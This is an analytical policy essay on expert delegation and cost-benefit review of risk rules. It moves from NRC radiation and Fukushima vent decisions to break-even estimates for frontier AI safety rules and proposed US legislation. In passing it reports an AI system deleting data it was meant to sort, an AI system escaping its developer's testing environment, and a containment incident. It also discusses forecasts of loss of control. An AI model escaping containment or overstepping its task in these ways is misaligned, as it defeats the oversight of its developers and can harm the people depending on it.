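The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a good test of delegation because critics accuse it both of giving in to fear and of neglecting catastrophe. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Noll (1996) points out in *Reforming Risk Regulation* that the earlier agency shut electricity customers and environmentalists out of licensing and never refused or significantly delayed a licence. After Congress gave environmentalists a hearing, licensing became so slow and safety rules so strict that, in Noll's view, nuclear power stopped being commercially viable. The groups that the specialists had to answer to contributed to this change, along with what the specialists knew.

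Public alarm also played a part. Reason's *Fear Itself* reports that Sunstein and Zeckhauser consider the 30-year halt in new construction after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island an overreaction. The official inquiry had concluded that the radiation released was too small to cause any detectable increase in cancer.

The current dispute is about much smaller doses. The NRC limits most workers to 5,000 millirem a year and members of the public to 100 from a licensed facility, while an average American receives about 300 from natural sources. Even when doses are below these limits, operators must keep them "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This principle rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is entirely safe. The EPA made a similar straight-line assumption about arsenic, and the evidence has a similar gap at low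 doses. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that below a few hundred millirem, researchers have great difficulty telling whether radiation or something else caused a cancer.

The model does not involve probability neglect, because it assigns a tiny risk to a tiny dose. The NRC also compared risks when it revised its rules in 1991, setting the limit for workers so that their chance of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. Even ALARA requires operators to consider the cost of reducing doses further. Critics have a better case against how ALARA works in practice, because the word "reasonably" sets no clear stopping point and a cautious operator or inspector can always ask for a slightly lower dose. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation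 safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared this to telling drivers to obey a limit of 55 miles per hour and also to drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable.

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider the model and ALARA and to consider adopting fixed limits. The order called both "flawed", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. That July, a report from Idaho National Laboratory argued for abolishing ALARA and raising the dose limits.

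The NRC proposed only a partial change in July 2026. Its rule would keep the linear no-threshold model and the main dose limits but remove ALARA. Operators would instead follow a graded approach, taking stricter measures as doses approached the limits. NRC officials stress that the limits are not changing, but the proposal would let some workers exceed certain annual limits if their total over several years stayed within bounds. It would also allow case-by-case exceptions to the limits for the public. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA for its own reactors and that the NRC planned to issue its final rules in November 2026.

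Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks clearer requirements will help companies build new, smaller ones faster, McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the agency abandoned ALARA while confirming the science behind it. McGuire writes that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants the United States to lead the world in nuclear energy, also supports keeping the model but has concerns about other parts of the proposal.

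The NRC expects the proposal to save industry, state regulators and the agency itself a combined $10.5 million or so a year. At $10 million per statistical life, one additional death a year would cancel nearly all of that. A common estimate is that a total dose of 2,000 rem across everyone exposed causes one fatal cancer. At that rate, the savings would disappear if 200,000 workers each received about 10 more millirem a year, roughly 3% of what they get from natural sources. If analysts assumed a 20-year delay before the deaths and discounted at 7%, the increase could be about four times as large before it canceled the savings.

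The agency's summary gives no number of additional cancers and concludes that exposure would stay "within safe limits", which is hard to reconcile with a model in which no dose is entirely safe. But $10.5 million a year is a small saving for a change that affects reactors, hospitals and laboratories across the country. It is little evidence that fear of low doses was costing existing operators a great deal, although the estimate may omit the value of building new reactors faster.

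### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The NRC had faced the opposite accusation after the 2011 accident at Fukushima. Thirty-one American boiling-water reactors had relatively small containment structures, many of them similar to those at Fukushima. If the fuel in such a reactor melts, operators may have to release steam and gas to keep the containment from bursting. A filter on the vent would trap much of the radioactive material.

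In a paper to the commissioners in November 2012, the NRC's staff recommended requiring filters, at a cost of about $15 million per reactor. They conceded that the quantifiable benefits did not exceed the costs, but justified the filters mainly by defence in depth, the practice of adding independent layers of protection in case the others fail. They also cited the uncertainty in estimates of severe accidents, the possibility of several reactors at one site failing together, and the use of filters in other countries. Operators might also hesitate less to open a filtered vent in an emergency.

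A simplified calculation shows why the uncertainty mattered. Suppose a reactor has 20 years left to run, so the filter costs $750,000 a year before discounting. If an accident in which the filter would help has a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening each year, the filter must prevent $37.5 billion of harm in that accident to be worth its cost. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, it must prevent only $3.75 billion.

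In March 2013 the commissioners declined to order filters. They required vents that would keep working during a severe accident and told the staff to study filtering through the slower process of writing a rule. In August 2015 they ended that work, after further analysis found that the reactors already met the agency's safety goals by a wide margin.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can say that the commissioners resisted an expensive reaction to a vivid accident, while critics can say that they ignored a rare catastrophe because the benefits of preventing it were hard to count. The critics have a good point about the safety goals, which measure each person's risk of death. After Fukushima, the authorities moved more than 100,000 people away from the area, and radiation killed few if any of them. An agency that judges an accident mainly by individual deaths will give little weight to the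 loss of a whole region.

The episode also shows that delegating a decision to an expert agency does not settle which experts will make it. The career specialists wanted the precaution, but the presidentially appointed commissioners refused. The more insulated group was more cautious here, whereas Breyer's plan assumes insulated officials would be calmer than politicians.

### Bias, capture and democratic control

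Kuran and Sunstein cite research showing that when events are very hard to predict, experts with scientific models can be more overconfident than laypeople who know how little they understand. Rare catastrophes are often this hard to predict. Anonymity may let reviewers speak more freely, but it does not remove their biases.

A narrow mission creates a different bias. Christopher DeMuth, who oversaw regulatory review under Reagan, thought that regulators most feared a conspicuous disaster within their own jurisdiction. They might therefore demand a 95% cut in a risk when a 90% cut would cost half as much. Breyer's central group is a reasonable answer because its members would see the whole budget. But Bagley and Revesz (2006) find no reason to think that being in the White House protects reviewers from the faults of other agencies. They also think theories that agencies regulate too little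 are at least as plausible as theories that they regulate too much.

If an industry captures its regulator, so that the agency serves the companies it oversees, the likely result is too little regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission's licensing record looks like an example. The vote on filters is harder to interpret, because commissioners who had never spoken to the industry could have reached the same decision from the staff's figures. Kuran and Sunstein expect lobbyists to target any new risk committee, but they think publishing comparisons of risks would expose favouritism and prompt other groups to push back. This works best when the people at risk know who they are, since the future victims of a disaster have no lobby.

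Critics also called Breyer's plan undemocratic. At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joe Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had already replied in the book that Congress delegates many decisions, and that a single group with published criteria would be easier to supervise than scattered officials. Noll doubts that politicians want such a group, because they often design agencies to respond when voters organise, for example by letting outside petitions set an agency's priorities. He adds that a central reviewer usually acts only after frightened citizens have started the regulatory process. He would give existing agencies more money to investigate risks early and publicise their findings, so that they shape the public debate instead of reacting to it.

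### When White House review changes agency science

Cost-benefit review and delegation to experts can also interfere with each other. Wagner (2015), in *A Place for Agency Expertise*, studied OIRA's role in the EPA's national air quality standards. The EPA submits these rules to a respected committee of outside scientists at every stage, but OIRA's formal review comes after the committee has finished. OIRA had only about two scientists on staff between 2009 and 2012.

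Wagner found that rules typically underwent several dozen recorded changes during OIRA's review, most of them technical. In at least two rules, the changes cut the required number of air monitors by about 20%. At the last minute in 2008, the EPA loosened its ozone standard for protecting crops and other aspects of public welfare, after its committee of outside experts had rejected such a move. The committee's former chair, Rogene Henderson, told Congress that "willful ignorance triumphed over sound science". A court later struck down the standard because the EPA had not adequately justified it.

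The evidence has gaps, partly because OIRA works largely in private. The EPA did not record the changes to several rules, and OIRA did not demand every change made during its review. Requiring fewer monitors may be a legitimate way to save money, though it also leaves less data for checking whether the air is clean. In one survey of EPA scientists that Wagner cites, nearly 100 of 1,586 respondents reported interference by the White House budget office, too few to show that it was routine.

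Sunstein, who ran OIRA for part of this period, replies that the office mostly gathers comments from specialists in other agencies. Pierce says the prospect of review led the EPA to hire more and better economists. He also cites studies finding that agencies exempt from review did less sophisticated analysis. Both sides may be right, because review could improve an agency's economics while weakening its science.

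Adding scientists to OIRA, as Breyer wanted, would make its technical suggestions better informed, but the suggestions would still not be public, and changes made after peer review would still not be peer reviewed. Wagner would shield an agency's scientists at certain stages and let political officials debate policy openly at others. Steinzor (2012) would go further and end White House review of individual rules. Undisclosed changes matter especially for rare catastrophes, because a small change to a technical assumption can remove most of a precaution's estimated benefit, and few people outside the agency would notice.

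### What US law now allows

Three recent changes have made it harder to insulate an expert agency. The first was *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the deference that judges had given since 1984 to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges may consider an agency's view, but they need not accept it. Congress can still give an agency discretion, such as by telling it to set "reasonable" standards. The decision also did not abolish deference to an agency's findings of fact, so the NRC's estimate of how often reactors fail should still carry weight in court.

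An agency that relies on an old statute to regulate a new hazard is in a weaker position. Agencies often do this because Congress now rarely passes major regulatory laws. Pierce observes that presidents usually have to act through agencies whose powers are 30 to 80 years old.

Trump's order of February 2025 also gave the White House more control over agencies' rules by subjecting independent commissions to the review that other agencies already faced. The NRC (2026) told state radiation officials that, because of the order, it would change when and how it consulted outside groups. Pierce had argued for extending the review to these commissions because nobody knew whether their major rules did more good than harm. The extension also exposes the commissions' technical work to the kind of private editing that Wagner describes.

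The third change concerns who can dismiss an agency's leaders. Congress had allowed presidents to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported such protections, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court was giving the president "unbridled authority".

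The ruling's reasoning applies to most commissions that exercise executive power. The law that created the NRC lists the same three grounds for removal, and Trump had already dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A president who dislikes a commission's estimate of a risk can now replace the people who approved it. That could help if the commissioners had given in to public panic, but it would do harm if the president had panicked or wanted to ignore a real danger. The decision did not concern the career staff whom Breyer wanted to protect, but their leaders now have more reason to please the president.

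The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the exception for now. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted 5 to 4 to let Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board, stay in office while she challenges her dismissal. The majority held that the administration was unlikely to succeed in defending the procedure it had used to dismiss her, and that its argument would in effect let presidents fire board members at will. The Court did not decide whether Trump could lawfully remove Cook for the mortgage fraud he alleges, and she could still contest the allegation.

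Copying the Federal Reserve's statute probably would not give a safety regulator the same protection, because the majority relied partly on a national tradition of shielding central banking from politics. Congress can still require an agency to publish its evidence, submit its work to outside scientists and explain why it rejected their advice. Those duties would make political interference easier to detect, but they would not stop a president from replacing officials who resisted it.

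## Working out what an AI safety rule is worth

Even an agency free of political interference would need figures to judge a rule on frontier AI. The harms people fear most from frontier AI have never happened, so break-even analysis is a natural place to start.

### A break-even illustration

Suppose a hypothetical safety rule costs $10 billion a year and analysts value a statistical life at $10 million.

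| Catastrophe | Loss | Required fall in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| One million deaths | $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points (1 in 1,000) |
| Deaths of all 340 million Americans | $3.4 quadrillion | about 0.0003 percentage points (1 in 340,000) |

The requirement for a disaster that kills one million people is demanding. If the yearly chance of such a disaster were 1 in 200, the rule would have to cut that chance by a fifth. The requirement for the larger catastrophe looks easy to meet, so it does little to show whether a rule is worthwhile. Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 340,000 in the chance of something that has never happened, so a supporter can claim that almost any rule achieves it, whether the rule requires pointless paperwork or a test that finds dangerous flaws. An opponent can claim just as easily that the rule raises the chance by the same amount, in which case it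 does $10 billion of harm a year on top of its cost.

The result is useful only when someone shows how much the rule changes the probability. Suppose a rule requires developers to test their models. If the tests catch 30% of dangerous flaws, developers fix half of the flaws caught, and dangerous flaws account for 20% of the total risk, the rule removes 3% of the total risk (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2). Researchers could measure the share of flaws caught by planting known flaws and counting how many the tests find. The share of risk that comes from such flaws and the size of the total risk are much harder to estimate.

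### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that policymakers should not use any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster might justify such an estimate by counting similar past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. A forecaster could also rely on a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how people might lose control of an AI system. The only remaining basis is personal judgment, which is credible only if the forecaster has a good record.

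A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that they can estimate the risk of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. For a risk of 1 in a million, the second forecaster's estimate is 10,000 times too high. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take something like 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because the scoring rule penalizes wrongly calling an event impossible far more than exaggerating a small risk.

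Their best evidence is how much estimates of the risk differ. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants had months to persuade one another and were paid for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

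Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That is a political judgment and does not follow from the weakness of the forecasts. They also say restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a prediction about an unprecedented event.

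The legal scholar Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments have long acted on dangers they could only roughly estimate, such as pandemics. Tokson also thinks forecasters can split the risk of AI wiping out humanity into three parts that do have precedents. To estimate the chance that developers will build AI more capable than people, they can look at the tasks where AI already outperforms people. To estimate the chance that such an AI would pursue harmful goals, they can study systems that have already gone wrong, such as one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. To estimate the chance that it would then wipe out humanity, they can look at the species that humans have driven extinct. They can then multiply the three probabilities to get the overall risk.

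Splitting the question makes the reasoning easier to check, but the answer is still imprecise. Suppose a forecaster gives the three parts probabilities of 40%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 0.8%. If the true probabilities are each half as large, the product is 0.1%, and if they are each twice as large, it is 6.4%. Species that humans drove extinct are also a poor guide to the risk from AI, because they didn't design humans and couldn't test them beforehand.

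Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn cites a study in which a worried group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. An expert who says 25% may have substantial evidence on both sides, with three times as much against the catastrophe as for it. Another may say 25% with almost no evidence either way, but in the same proportion. Only the first has much basis for the number. Separate answers would show an official how much of a forecast is guesswork, but they would not supply the single figure that a cost-benefit analysis needs.

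### Whether experts are calmer than the public

People who favor delegating to specialists assume that specialists will weigh the odds when frightened people do not. With AI, many of the people raising the alarm are specialists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest published survey, covers 2,778 researchers. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Tokson's statement that most experts put the chance at 10% or more is therefore true for only some wordings.

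The survey may also overstate the field's concern. Most of the about 20,000 researchers invited did not take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed that AI poses an existential threat.

Newer evidence points the same way, though. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s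 human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Individual warnings are weak evidence of what the whole field thinks, but the survey suggests that these two researchers are not isolated.

The public is worried too. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults in mid-September. Seventeen percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause development, and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another poll that month, in which Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. The Politico poll took place within a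 week of the researchers' warnings, which may have made the danger easier to picture.

These polls do not show whether the public or the researchers are more worried, because nobody can convert "moderate" into a percentage. But the researchers are clearly worried, and the least worried group is the superforecasters, who specialize in forecasting, not AI. At Love Canal, by contrast, the residents were more afraid than the scientists who reviewed the evidence. The researchers' answers also do not look like probability neglect. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and wants to slow AI down is taking the odds into account, even if the 5% is badly wrong.

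### Whose forecasts of AI progress have done best

Predictions about AI's abilities can be scored, unlike predictions about extinction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that events the leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

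Some forecasts underestimated AI progress by a large margin. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

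Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. As Todd acknowledges, most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or national output yet.

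This record weakens the belief that very capable AI is far away, which is one reason for calm. It also gives some reason to trust AI experts over superforecasters on the speed of progress. It does not show that AI experts are better at judging whether a capable system would kill people, because someone can predict test scores accurately and still misjudge that danger. Company leaders' success at predicting their own products is an even weaker reason to trust them about danger, since they have money at stake in how governments respond.

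### How much the disagreement matters

How much the disagreement matters depends on what the rule costs. The table shows how much of the extinction risk the illustrative $10 billion rule would have to remove to break even. It counts only American deaths and spreads each estimate of extinction by 2100 evenly over 75 years.

| Source of the estimate | Chance by 2100 | Yearly chance | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
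|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group cited by Lohn | 0.1% | 1 in 75,000 | 22% |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | 6% |
| Median AI expert, 2022 | 3% | 1 in 2,500 | 0.7% |
| Worried group cited by Lohn | 25% | 1 in 260 | 0.08% |

A rule that removed a quarter of the risk would pass in every row, and one that removed none would fail in every row. For a rule of this size, evidence that it works would be more useful than agreement about the chance of extinction. Someone who puts that chance at 1 in a million by 2100 would still reject the rule, because even eliminating the risk entirely would be worth only about $45 million a year.

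A long halt to AI development could cost far more. At $300 billion a year, it would have to lower the yearly risk by about 1 in 11,000 to justify the expense. The superforecasters put the entire yearly risk below that, while the AI experts put it at about five times that. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against expensive restrictions but much weaker against modest safety rules.

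### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks how large the whole effort should be. He begins with the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. He compares this with COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people at risk. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activity, though Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

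In his model, people choose how much of their income to give up during a period of danger. At the end of it, the catastrophe either happens or the danger passes for good. If they spend x, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, spending could remove at most half of it, and the danger lasts ten years. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Jones counts only people alive today.

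| Case | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money could remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Counting future people equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports in *What's the Price Tag for Preventing an AI Apocalypse?* that 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year and that Jones thinks the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

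These results fail a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the main case, it lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to express the value of a life in single years of income but spending as a share of ten years' income, which would make the benefit look ten times too large.

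Jones's test for when to spend nothing leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies the effectiveness of spending (0.5) by the length of the danger in years (10) and by the value of removing all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's income). If the result is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. The main case gives 3. But if analysts measure the value of removing the risk against ten years' income instead of one, 0.6 becomes 0.06 and the result falls to 0.3, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

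Jones's starting point still holds without the model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction over the decade by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Again, it is hard to know whether spending can achieve this. Jones had no data on how effective the spending would be, so he chose figures that seemed plausible.

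### Asking insurers to price written scenarios

One proposal for producing better figures comes from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. The instructions specify the weight of the explosive, the amount of caesium and the wind speed. Insurers then work out what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

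Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, would adapt this exercise to frontier AI. They argue that the difficulty goes beyond deep uncertainty, in which people can at least name the possible outcomes, because nobody has yet imagined some of the ways AI could cause a disaster. Their process has three steps:

1. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what causes each one and what might stop it.
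2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely each account is and how much damage it would do.
3. Officials combine the estimates into a summary, and the teams repeat the process with new scenarios.

Each round of writing describes some disasters that no one had imagined, so analysts stop treating them as impossible. The underwriters need to be separate because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to reduce exaggerated fear as well as complacency, since an underwriter has to examine every step of a frightening story.

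The method could also help supply the missing evidence about a rule's effects. Underwriters could price each scenario with and without the rule. If the rule lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 500 to 1 in 800, it would reduce expected losses from that scenario alone by $750 million a year.

But the terrorism precedent supports only half of the proposal. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate the losses from an attack they are told to assume has happened. They do not have to estimate how likely the attack is, and likelihood is the figure most in dispute for AI. Underwriters normally learn from claims, and rare catastrophes produce almost none. Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model, which cannot show that real underwriters would make good estimates. The method looks more promising for disasters that resemble known ones, such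 as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, than for human extinction.

### Countervailing risks of AI rules

A rule on AI can cause harm too. The table lists four countervailing risks and a way to estimate each.

| Countervailing risk | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Later medical advances | Lives a new treatment would save each year × years of delay |
| Later economic gains | Extra yearly output from AI × years of delay |
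| Work moving to less careful developers | Share of work that moves × difference in risk between developers |
| Lower household incomes | Cost of the rule ÷ spending that leads to one death |

Suppose AI-designed treatments would save 20,000 American lives a year and a rule delays them by three months. Because of the delay, 5,000 people would die, a loss of $50 billion at $10 million per life. To make up for that, the rule would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills one million people by 0.5 percentage points. The length of the delay is difficult to estimate. If clinical trials take up most of the time needed to bring a drug to patients, holding back a new AI model for three months may delay the drug by much less. Analysts could check how long earlier models took to affect drug development.

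Analysts should estimate economic losses with similar care. If AI would raise US output by 1%, or about $310 billion a year, a one-month delay would cost about $26 billion. But AI has had little effect on national output so far, so analysts should not assume that every delayed model would bring gains that large.

A delay also differs from giving up AI altogether. In an earlier model, Jones found that fairly large risks of extinction could be worth taking in return for rapid growth if AI also helped people live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of that model written for non-economists, adds the option of pausing to work on safety. It also allows for some economic growth without AI, which gives people less to gain from AI and so less reason to accept high risks.

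A rule could increase risk if it pushes work to developers it doesn't cover. Suppose careful developers create a yearly risk of 0.10 percentage points and a rule cuts this to 0.05, while developers outside its reach would create a risk of 0.30 by doing the same work. If 20% of the work moves, the total risk is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, the same as without the rule. If more than 20% moves, the rule increases the risk. Analysts could estimate the share that moves by tracking where customers, staff and computing power go after one country or state adopts a rule and its neighbours do not.

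Companies have a reason to exaggerate this danger. As Jones describes it, each AI company can tell itself that it is safer than its rivals and should therefore stay in the race. They cannot all be right, so an analyst should look for independent evidence of which developers are more careful.

Lost income is likely to matter least. Estimates are disputed, but at a middling figure of about $100 million of spending per death, a rule costing $10 billion a year would lead to about 100 deaths a year. Those deaths matter, but a disaster that kills one million people would need only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year to cause as many deaths on average. A fair analysis would also count unintended benefits. For example, better security at AI companies might protect customers' data as well as prevent the theft of a dangerous model.

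### California's rules on automated decisions

OIRA would probably not stop a federal AI rule that the president wanted, but an economic assessment can still affect the argument over a rule, as one did in California, where the harms were less dramatic. The state requires one for every major regulation. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency prepared an economic assessment for a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and the use of automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The agency estimated that the package would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. Most of the benefits it expressed in dollars came from preventing cybercrime, and it had no comparable figure for protecting people from unfair automated decisions.

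The agency narrowed the rules in May 2025. It limited the requirements for automated decisions to systems that fully or substantially replace human judgment, and dropped provisions on targeted advertising. Its staff estimated that these changes would cut the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules from more than $800 million to less than $150 million.

Opponents of the original rules cited the assessment's cost figures, but the assessment was only one of several pressures on the agency. Business groups, legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom had called for narrower rules, and some critics argued that the agency was exceeding its legal powers. The assessment probably contributed to the narrowing, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive. Californians could see how much businesses would save under the narrower rules, but not how many more people would lose a job or a loan because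 of a faulty system.

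## Choosing who should judge AI risk

The estimates behind a rule on frontier AI are so uncertain that much depends on who makes them and how officials are allowed to use them. People who fear overreaction and people who fear neglect want different things from the body that makes the estimates.

People who fear overreaction want officials to quantify a rule's benefits and review the rule before it takes effect. They also want the decision to be somewhat insulated from public alarm, such as the alarm over Love Canal.

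People who fear that AI risk will be neglected want officials to be required to examine inaction, as in Livermore's proposed Catastrophic Risk Review. They also want officials to be able to act on incomplete evidence, because nobody will have complete evidence about an unprecedented disaster until it happens, and they want staff who study events that have not happened.

The two lists conflict mainly over what officials should do while the evidence is incomplete, but they overlap a good deal. Both sides need a credible estimate of the odds, one to show that a fear is exaggerated and the other to show that officials are ignoring a danger. Both want written reasons. Both want officials who can withstand pressure, whether it comes from frightened voters or from companies that would prefer no rules. Both also gain when officials can undo a measure, because a restriction that expires limits the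 cost of a false alarm and so makes early action easier to justify. Together the lists suggest five questions to ask about any institution:

1. Who estimates the probabilities?
2. Does anyone review decisions to do nothing?
3. Does the body publish its reasons?
4. Can it resist political pressure?
5. Can it act quickly and reverse itself?

### What is on offer

The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI at the start of June 2026, a day before OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them. By August 3 the administration had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating these models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this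 gave no details. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of September 10.

The arrangement has since become less voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*.

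In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan were already preparing AI legislation when a vivid event added urgency, as happened with Superfund and train control. They circulated the Great American AI Act in early June and introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Trahan, co-sponsor Erin Houchin linked the bill to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, later sought to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

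The July version has three tiers of duties, and each tier also includes the duties of the tiers above it in the table. Revenue and spending cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
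| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor each year; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

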